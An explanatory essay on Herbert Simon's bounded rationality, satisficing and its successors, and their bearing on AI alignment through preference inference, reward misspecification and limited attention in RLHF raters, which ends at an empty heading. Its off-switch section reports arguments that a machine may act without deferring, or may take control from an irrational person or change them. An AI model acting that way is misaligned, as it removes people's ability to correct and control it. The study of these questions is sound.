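# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality in AI alignment and agent design

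## Simon's theory of limited choice and its two successors

Bounded rationality is rational behavior suited to the information and computing capacity an agent has. The idea comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American who trained as a political scientist, worked in economics, psychology and computer science, and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978 for research on decisions inside organizations. Economists of Simon's day explained choice with an "economic man" who knows every option, foresees what each would bring, and picks the best. Real people lack the information and computing power for that. Simon concluded that a theory of rational choice has to describe how people search for options and when they stop.

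The idea has since become important in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A machine that serves people must work out what they want, often from choices they made badly or in a hurry, and the machine has limits of its own. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) attribute AI safety researchers' recent interest in the idea to the difficulty of aligning a system with humans whose thinking is limited and whose preferences may be inconsistent.

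### What a perfect maximizer would need

Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*s*)

where *s* runs over the outcomes that action *a* might have. A coin toss that wins €20 on heads and loses €10 on tails has an expected utility of ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5 for someone who values each euro equally. AI researchers more often speak of a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that stands for what an agent wants. It plays much the same part as utility, except that a designer usually writes it or a program learns it, and either can get it wrong.

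The case for maximizing expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out its three conditions. An agent must be able to rank any two gambles, without the rankings forming a cycle. No gamble may be infinitely better than another. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison must not reverse the preference. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some utility function, but the theorem doesn't describe how they arrive at a choice. Many economists were content with that, while Simon thought the process of choosing was the interesting part.

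According to Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the classical theory requires a person to foresee every possible outcome, assign each a definite payoff, rank all the payoffs, and know either what each action leads to or the probability of each result. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. The theory also requires people to work out the logical consequences of what they already know. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory's modern form, gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so complying fully with the theory means computing it, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

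### Searching until something is good enough

Simon's alternative keeps the actions, outcomes and payoffs of the classical model but simplifies the agent's task, starting with the payoffs. The agent scores each outcome as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0) rather than grading outcomes finely. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, which a person selling a house in 1955 might set at $15,000.

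The agent then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If *S*′ is the set of satisfactory outcomes and *S*ₐ is the set of outcomes that action *a* might have, then *S*ₐ must lie wholly inside *S*′. The agent needs no probabilities, and it needs much less information than a full survey would require, because it only has to investigate the actions that seem to lead toward *S*′. Options usually appear one after another, and the agent takes the first that passes. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "sufficing" and "satisfying".

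A fixed aspiration level does not guarantee that any option will be satisfactory, or that only a few will. Simon therefore lets the level change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, until one qualifies. An agent can also respond to failure by considering more options. Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening the search rather than lowering its aspiration level.

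The two-valued score treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though a seller would prefer the second. Simon replies that the seller may never face the two together, because offers come in sequence and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The score may also be a fair approximation when extra money above the threshold adds little. Satisficing also works without a common scale for different goals. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may lack the common scale that a maximizer needs, but can still set a separate threshold for each and take the first job that clears them all.

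The 1955 paper contains all of this but not the phrase "bounded rationality". Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* that the term first appears in Simon's work in 1957.

### Selling a house in three days

Simon worked out the house sale algebraically in an appendix, but invented figures make the result easier to see. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount between $100,000 and $200,000, and must take whatever offer comes on day three.

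The seller can find the best policy by reasoning backward from day three. An offer that day is worth $150,000 on average, so on day two the seller should accept only offers above $150,000. Half of day-two offers are above that amount, and those average $175,000. A seller who reaches day two can therefore expect ½ × 175,000 + ½ × 150,000 = $162,500, which becomes the acceptance price for day one. A day-one offer exceeds that price with probability 0.375, and such offers average $181,250. The whole plan is worth 0.375 × 181,250 + 0.625 × 162,500, or about $169,500. Simon's general rule also sets today's acceptance price equal to what the seller can expect from refusing today and acting optimally afterwards.

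A seller who uses an acceptance price of $150,000 on both days has an expected sale price of ½ × 175,000 + ½ × 162,500 = $168,750, less than $800 below the optimum.

| Acceptance price, day one and day two | Expected sale price |
|---|---|
| None (take the first offer) | $150,000 |
| $110,000 and $110,000 | $154,950 |
| $150,000 and $150,000 | $168,750 |
| $162,500 and $150,000 (optimal) | about $169,500 |
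| $190,000 and $190,000 | $158,550 |

The table makes satisficing look slightly better than it is, because the $150,000 threshold happens to sit in the middle of the range of offers. A seller who guessed $190,000 would lose most of the benefit of waiting. The two sellers differ in what they must know. The optimizing seller needs the probability distribution of offers for every remaining day to compute the optimal prices, while the satisficing seller needs only a threshold and today's offer. That threshold can come from experience. Simon's seller starts high, watches what people offer, and moves the price up or down until a bid meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

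### Procedural rationality and the first heuristic programs

Two decades later, Simon named the underlying distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). He called behavior substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. One can judge substantive rationality from the action and the situation, but judging procedural rationality requires knowing how the agent reached the decision and what cognitive resources it had.

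The travelling-salesman problem shows why the difference matters. A salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Measuring every route would find it, but 20 cities allow about 60 million billion routes. Exact methods have solved some instances with tens of thousands of cities, so Simon was too pessimistic in holding that the optimum was out of reach for all but small problems. But in the worst case, the computing time of every known exact method grows explosively with the number of cities. A firm that must send out its vans in the morning needs a procedure that finds short routes quickly, and advice to "take the shortest route" doesn't give it one.

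Chess illustrates the same point, with an opponent. In 1955 Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play. He could cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100 by looking for moves that led toward clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies to them. He had tried only two positions, and the figure measures how much work the method saves, not how well it plays. Later studies of expert players, which Simon reviews in the 1976 essay, found a similar amount of search, with masters seldom considering as many as 100 branches before moving. Masters also recognize a great many familiar patterns of pieces and stop when a move looks good enough. Today's chess programs beat every human player, and they too choose moves without working the game out to the end.

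A rule that shortens search in this way, with no guarantee of the best answer, is a heuristic. Simon and Allen Newell, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, used heuristics in some of the earliest AI programs. Their Logic Theorist (1956) looked for proofs of theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Generating every valid deduction from the axioms would eventually produce any given theorem, but usually only after a long time. The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove B, it searched the axioms and earlier theorems for a statement of the form "A implies B", then tried to prove A. It stopped at the first proof it found. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, though it could miss a proof that existed.

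The General Problem Solver, which the three began in 1957, separated the method of search from the subject matter. Its central heuristic, means-ends analysis, was to compare the present state with the goal, pick out a difference, and choose an operation that reduces it. If the operation is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal. A traveller in Boston who wants to be in Rome needs a flight, but must first get to the airport, so the next problem is finding a taxi. Planning from the goal lets the traveller ignore nearly everything else one could do in Boston. The program could handle logic exercises and puzzles, but people had to supply the list of differences and the operations that reduce them, and nobody has such a list for most problems outside the laboratory.

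### Ecological rationality

Simon left open which shortcuts are good. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues answer that this depends on where people use them. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) count a heuristic as more ecologically rational the better it fits the way its surroundings are organized. They present this as a return to a neglected half of Simon's theory, the structure of the task. Simon had compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with that structure as one blade and the mind's limits as the other. Todd and Gigerenzer also mean their definition as an answer to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments, beginning in the 1970s, catalogued ways human judgment departs from logic and probability theory. Gigerenzer holds that whether such a departure is a mistake depends on how well the judgment works.

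The best-known heuristic of this school is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein modelled on satisficing in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). It is a rule for using cues to guess which of two things scores higher on some measure. A cue's validity is the share of cases it gets right among those where it distinguishes the two things. For example, when one German city has a team in the top football league and another does not, the city with the team is larger in 87% of cases. If a person has heard of only one of the two things, and being well known tends to go with a high score, the person picks that one. Otherwise the person checks the most valid cue, moves to the next if the two things tie, and stops at the first cue that separates them. That cue decides the guess, however many later cues point the other way.

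Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, use the rule to guess which of two American cities has the higher homelessness rate. Rent control is the most valid of their six cues. Los Angeles has it and Chicago does not, so the guess is correctly Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans tie on rent control, so the guess depends on the second cue, a low vacancy rate, which correctly points to Chicago. The rule fails for New York and Chicago because New York has rent control but Chicago has the higher homelessness rate.

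To test take-the-best, they compared it with multiple regression, the standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the data and adds up the results. They fitted each method to a random half of 50 cities and then tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best was more accurate on the second, using fewer than three cues on average while regression used all six. The pattern held across 20 data sets on subjects from house prices to rainfall. Todd and Gigerenzer report that take-the-best beat regression and the two other methods tested by at least two percentage points on cases not used to fit the methods.

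Take-the-best can predict better than regression even though it ignores information, because a small sample contains chance patterns as well as real ones. Regression must estimate a weight for every cue, taking account of how the cues overlap, and with only 25 cities to learn from, it fits some of the chance patterns too, which is called overfitting. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error a method would make on average over many samples, and variance, the amount its answers change from one sample to the next. Take-the-best has more bias but less variance, which can make it more accurate overall when data are scarce. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment that isolates the effect. Researchers found the order of nine cues about German cities that gave the highest accuracy on half of the cities. On the other half, this order did worse than the simple order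 by validity.

The advantage has limits, some of which the theory's defenders acknowledge. If each cue matters more than all later cues together (weights such as ½, ¼, ⅛), no weighted sum can beat take-the-best. When there are many cues of similar value, counting them works better. People seem to respond to this difference. In an experiment where participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, their choices came to resemble take-the-best when the feedback rewarded it, and moved away from it when the feedback favored weighing all the cues.

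The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two further criticisms. First, counting only the cues looked up omits the work of learning the cues' validities and sorting them, which must be done before the rule can run. Second, the early contests left out standard machine-learning methods, which Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues later found did just as well. The contests are therefore good evidence that a simple rule can match an elaborate one, but weaker evidence that people use this particular rule.

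### Resource-rational analysis

The other successor takes the opposite attitude to optimization. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, keep the maximizer and change what it maximizes. They borrow the idea from a standard for AI programs, bounded optimality, which asks for the best program a given machine can run. Among the heuristics that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is the *h* that maximizes

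E[*u*(result)] − E[cost of computation]

The first term is the expected utility of the decision or belief that the heuristic produces. The second is the expected cost of the time and mental resources the heuristic uses, which the person could have used for something else. A researcher using the method specifies the problem, assumes which mental operations are available and what they cost, derives the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

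Their clearest example is anchoring, in which people who start from an initial number and adjust it tend to end up too close to where they started. Kahneman and Tversky counted this as a bias, and the usual explanation is that people think too little. On the resource-rational account, the mind improves its guess through small adjustments that would eventually reach the correct answer. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones improve the guess less.

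As a toy example, suppose the first guess, or anchor, is off by 100 points, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and each adds a time penalty equal to 5 points of error. After four adjustments, the error is 6.25 and the penalty is 20, for a total of 26.25. A fifth would raise the total to about 28, so the best policy is to stop at four, with an estimate that still leans toward the anchor. If time pressure raises the penalty to 20 points per adjustment, the best policy is to stop at two and accept an error of 25. Limited computation therefore produces a systematic error, always toward the anchor. This differs from the random error in Boltzmann rationality, a model in which better options are merely more likely to be chosen.

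Lieder and Griffiths treat other apparent failures the same way. Asked to predict a random sequence that is 70% X, people guess X about 70% of the time and are right in 58% of cases, although always guessing X would make them right in 70%. Someone who ran a single quick mental simulation and acted on it would guess this way, and when little is at stake, one simulation can be the best number to run. Satisficing is also optimal for certain problems where information is costly. A computer search for resource-rational strategies produced a new heuristic, part satisficing and part take-the-best, for low-stakes gambles with one dominant outcome. A later experiment found people using it for just those gambles. Because the prediction came before the data, this is a better test than explaining a known bias after the fact.

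### Does an optimal amount of search exist?

Each school can explain the other's favorite findings, so they disagree about what the explanations assume. Simon had seen the issue in 1955, when he wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if payoffs and the cost of finding options were measurable on one scale. But "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs", and it has no set of weights for comparing goals of different kinds. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the first problem creates a regress, which lets unbounded rationality in "through the back door". To stop searching exactly when the costs exceed the benefits, one must estimate what further search would bring, and this can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem.

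Lieder and Griffiths answer that nobody has to solve this problem when making a choice, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it in advance. The resulting rule may be very simple. They also weaken the standard for creatures with limited experience, whose heuristic need only be the best one given the information they and their ancestors have gathered. They do not expect people to meet even this standard perfectly, and they offer the theory as a method for finding explanations rather than a new test of who is rational.

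This removes the regress, since a bird can have a well-tuned rule for leaving a berry bush without knowing what its time is worth. A practical problem remains, because researchers can make almost any habit look optimal by adjusting the assumed costs until the model fits, and only independent measurements or fresh predictions guard against that. Simon's remark about weights is harder to answer. The formula subtracts costs from utility, so it works only if there is a utility to subtract them from. If a job-seeker has never settled how much salary a better climate is worth, there is no optimal search length for evolution to have found.

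## Inferring what people want from imperfect behavior

If people stop searching before they have considered all their options, their choices are an unreliable guide to what they want. This is a problem for one of the best-known proposals in AI alignment. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines would have to learn them, and Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

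Behavior also reflects people's cognitive limits. A Go player who makes a losing move almost always wants to win and has overlooked the opponent's reply. A machine that assumed the move served the player's goal would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of how players choose their moves.

### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for the inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert needs a reward function that makes the robot perform well, whether or not it matches the expert's goals. Someone trying to find out what a person wants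 needs the correct reward function. Alignment requires this second use, which is harder.

The simplest model of human choice assumes that people always take the best action, which turns the Go player into a lover of defeat. The usual alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(*a*) = exp(β · *Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · *Q*(*b*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, including the later rewards if the person then acted as well as possible, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses better options. When one of two options is better by 1 unit, the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

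A machine can run the formula backward to infer preferences from choices. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100. If β is 1, tea is worth about 1 unit more to them than coffee, and if β is 5, only about 0.2 units more. They prefer tea in both cases, but their choices alone don't show whether the preference is weak and followed carefully or strong and followed carelessly.

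The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random errors, unlike Simon's model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option. The Go player would have to know the value of every legal move and still sometimes fail to play the best one. Simon's players examine a few promising lines and never learn the value of the rest.

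The two models predict different mistakes. A player who looks four moves ahead will fall into a five-move trap every time, however high the stakes. A Boltzmann player will rarely fall into it, because the loss would be so large. If a real player keeps falling into the trap, the easiest way to explain this with the Boltzmann model is to infer that the player doesn't much mind losing.

### Modelling a particular bias

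Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random can predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. Evans and colleagues therefore built two kinds of systematic error into their model of choice: false beliefs and a bias toward the present called hyperbolic discounting.

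A hyperbolic discounter might divide the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. This person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, the preference flips. A naive planner does not foresee the flip, while a sophisticated planner does and plans around it.

The researchers tested the idea in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. To illustrate the bias with invented numbers, suppose a donut is worth 10 and a cafe meal 18, each divided by 1 plus the number of steps away. When the walker is three steps from a donut shop and five from the cafe, the donut counts as 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal as 18/6 = 3, so the walker sets off for the cafe. At the donut shop's door, the donut counts as 10 and the meal, two steps further on, as 18/3 = 6. A naive walker goes in, while a sophisticated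 walker with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Someone who had wanted a donut from the start would have no reason to take the naive route, because the other branch was closer.

The program infers tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels from such routes. It calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of these, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. In one test, given three trips by the same person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise.

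Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so an even split is possible. The result suggests that people do more than count visits, but not that most of them take temptation into account. In another experiment, 120 people gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, but they had already watched the walker choose the cafe twice. People who hadn't seen those choices favored more ordinary explanations, such as that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop.

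More recent work applies the method to limits on computation. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with bounded memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who attend to only part of a scene. Each model helps with the limit its designers anticipated, but real people have all of these limits at once.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

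Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot determine both a person's preferences and their biases from behavior alone. If it could, its designers would not have to list the biases themselves. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior. They assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, π, so further observation cannot help. Any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π fits the evidence perfectly.

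Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. In the case of the smoker, three of them are:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants every cigarette and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates every cigarette and always does the worst thing |
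| Indifferent: produces the same behavior for any reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |

All three accounts predict exactly the same smoking as the sensible one, in which the person wants to quit but gives in to craving. However, a helpful machine would act very differently depending on which account it believed. If it believed the greedy account, it would fetch cigarettes. If it believed the anti-greedy account, it would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do, including eating and sleeping.

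When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair of goals and planning method by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since the pair determines the behavior, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Each absurd pair adds only a line or two to that program, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. A sensible account has to add details about the person's biases. For example, anchoring seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include the size of each effect.

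Choosing the simplest explanation of behavior does not even distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever it receives, the behavior stays the same and the code is only a few characters longer. This is proven for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that the same person's answer can change.

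They conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs have to come from somewhere other than the behavior itself. For example, the machine might assume that sincere regret usually marks a mistake. The smoker's complaints would then be evidence of a wish to quit, rather than just more behavior to explain. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

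Seeing a person's reasoning would only partly help an observer infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has a better hand. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she makes the same call. An observer could use her reasoning to tell the cases apart only if they already knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

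In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid specifying a planner by training a system on examples of behavior paired with the correct reward function. In simulated robot tasks, the system inferred goals even from very poor demonstrations. The method requires that new behavior come from the same kind of source as the training examples, and that someone supply the correct reward functions for training. In a robot task the experimenter can set the goal, but whoever labels the smoker's behavior has to make a normative judgment about which reward function is correct.

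### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of human choice will be exact, so there will always be some mismatch between the assumed model and how people really choose, which is called misspecification. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small mismatches can cause large errors in the inferred reward in the worst case, but cause only small errors under certain conditions. When those conditions hold, more accurate psychological models should steadily improve the machines that use them.

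The worst case involves continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However close the assumed model of human behavior is to the truth, there is a possible human for whom the inferred reward function is badly wrong. This can happen when the model is wrong about exactly the actions the machine observes. For example, a driver might turn the wheel to almost exactly 12.345 degrees far more often than the model predicts, but only when pursuing one very unusual goal. The range of angles is so narrow that the model remains almost perfect overall, but a machine that sees that angle misses overwhelming evidence of the unusual goal. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in such a specific way.

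The more hopeful result is an upper limit on the error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) · E[KL(true behavior ‖ assumed behavior)]

The symbols θ\* and θ̃ stand for the numbers that define the true and inferred reward functions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Halving the model's divergence also halves the upper limit on the squared error.

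The limit holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity, with strength *c*. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with demonstrations from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward function improved as the researchers changed their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play toward how these people played. However, the landing pad's position was the only unknown in the reward function, so there was far less room for error than in inferring a person's values.

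In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a distant function, but the same behavior is still best. A function with tiny rewards is very close to its own negative, even though the two favor opposite behavior. They also call log-concavity "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues never establish that it usually holds.

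Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error about behavior can reverse the inferred preferences. At β = 1, someone who values tea 0.02 units above coffee picks it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency can make one person look like the other. The mistake matters little in this example because the person barely cares which drink they get, but the measure doesn't reflect how much is at stake.

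Their result about discounting is more troubling. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a reward one step away counts for 99% of the same reward now. Suppose that entering a room gains 990 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000. For someone with a factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so the room is neutral. For someone with a factor of 0.98, it counts as 980, so the room is worth 10 points. If two people both have a factor of 0.99 but only one has a reward function that includes these rewards and penalties, they behave identically. A machine that wrongly assumes 0.98 will infer the same reward function for both, although at 0.98 the two functions value the room differently. Larger rewards and penalties can make that difference arbitrarily large, so the machine can be badly wrong about at least one of them.

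Hong and colleagues have a formula that limits the effect of the same mistake, but it offers little protection in this case. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of up to 400, even though the divergence cannot exceed about 4.6 if the model gives every action at least a 1% chance. Skalse and Abate's result covers every conceivable reward function, including ones with very odd rooms. They acknowledge that excluding such functions could restore some guarantees, as long as the true one is not excluded. So far, the experiments are more encouraging than the theory, but they are also much simpler than the problem they represent.

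Even by Skalse and Abate's measure, a wrong β is harmless if people really follow the Boltzmann rule and the machine has nothing else wrong, because it still ranks everything correctly, as in the tea example. Misjudging the amount of random error therefore matters much less than overlooking a systematic error. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of the earlier theory, a machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to identify the best behavior only if people take the best action more often than any other. The smoker and the naive walker don't, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

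### When mistakes are informative

A bias can even help a machine infer what a person wants, if the machine has an accurate model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the machine's inferences. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic with one of four possible sets of goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goals were, so the machine did little better than chance, assigning the true set a probability of about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. A machine that modeled this short-sightedness typically assigned the true set a probability of about 50%.

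The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' machine assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, it could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behavior. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away, and the machine infers that the small one is nearly as good as the large one. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often still better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

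Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar for people who are still learning what they like. A film viewer who tries several genres and settles on thrillers reveals a favorite, but possibly nothing about how the other genres compare. If the viewer keeps choosing among all the genres with Boltzmann noise, and their estimates of what they enjoy become accurate, an observer can eventually infer how much they like each genre from how often they choose it.

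### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Since no inference about preferences is certain, a machine should take its uncertainty into account. An assistance game models a machine that serves a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. Russell argues that this uncertainty makes the machine more deferential and easier to control, and the standard illustration is an off switch.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine instead proposes the action, a person who can always tell whether it is good will allow it when it is and switch the machine off when it isn't. The expected utility is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

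If the person decides wrongly with probability *q*, in either direction, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*

which is better than acting only while *q* is below 0.4. That threshold is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With these payoffs the rule is general: deferring pays as long as the person makes fewer mistakes than the machine would. A machine that is 95% sure the action is good gains from deferring only if the person errs less than 5% of the time.

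The machine's deference therefore depends on its model of human error. If the person errs 10% of the time and the machine believes the figure is 50%, it will act on its own for an expected payoff of 2 when deferring would have brought 5. The case for deference also weakens as the machine becomes more capable, even if its model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine devoted to serving an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. It might also change the person, for example into a perfect maximizer of their own reward function. They note that their formalism has no term for self-determination, so nothing in it counts against this.

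## Learning from human raters with limited attention

Chatbot developers learn what people want by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards learned from many such judgments. A rater with only a few minutes for each pair will often choose before checking everything that matters, much as Simon's theory would predict.

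### From paired answers to a trained model

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate reward model to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model but usually relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

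That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one of two items depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by exp(*r*(*y*₁)) gives the same expression. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices.

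The model assumes that each answer has one stable score, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between the two scores. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they didn't object. One person praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so the original choices may still have been sound, but they were evidently not firm opinions.

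Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue against inferring the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with a spelling mistake fixed or with dangerous medical advice removed, so Bradley–Terry gives the two corrections about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay for the better answer in about 25,000 comparisons, and the amounts did not follow the distribution Bradley–Terry implies.

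### Close answers and hidden flaws

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the second assumption with a model of limited attention. If a rater chooses the first answer with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero for an even split. Xing's model sets them to

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the true difference, the one the rater would find after considering everything relevant. β is how much attention the rater gives this difference, and it can vary from pair to pair. η is a default tendency unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the more familiar format. Bradley–Terry is the special case where η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

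Suppose two summaries differ in true quality by only 0.1, and the rater gives them full attention (β = 1). The log-odds are 0.1, so the rater picks the better summary 52.5% of the time. Now suppose two answers about a medicine differ by 2 because one gets the dose wrong, but the error is hard to spot and β is only 0.05. The log-odds are again 0.1. Bradley–Terry therefore treats both pairs as near-ties, although the second pair, which is the one that matters for safety, differs greatly in quality and only looks close because the flaw is hidden.

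Collecting more votes does not separate the two cases, because the votes reveal only the sum η + β · Δ. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone cannot separate a person's goals from their biases. Even finding out which answer is better takes many more votes when attention is limited. If a researcher knew that β was 0.05 and η was zero for the medicine pair, and knew the size of the difference but not its direction, Xing's bound would require at least 325 votes to keep the chance of error to 5%, compared with at least 2 under full attention.

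When raters share a default tendency, it shifts all their votes the same way, and averaging over more raters would not remove this systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might shift raters' votes in this way, but this is still a hypothesis.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

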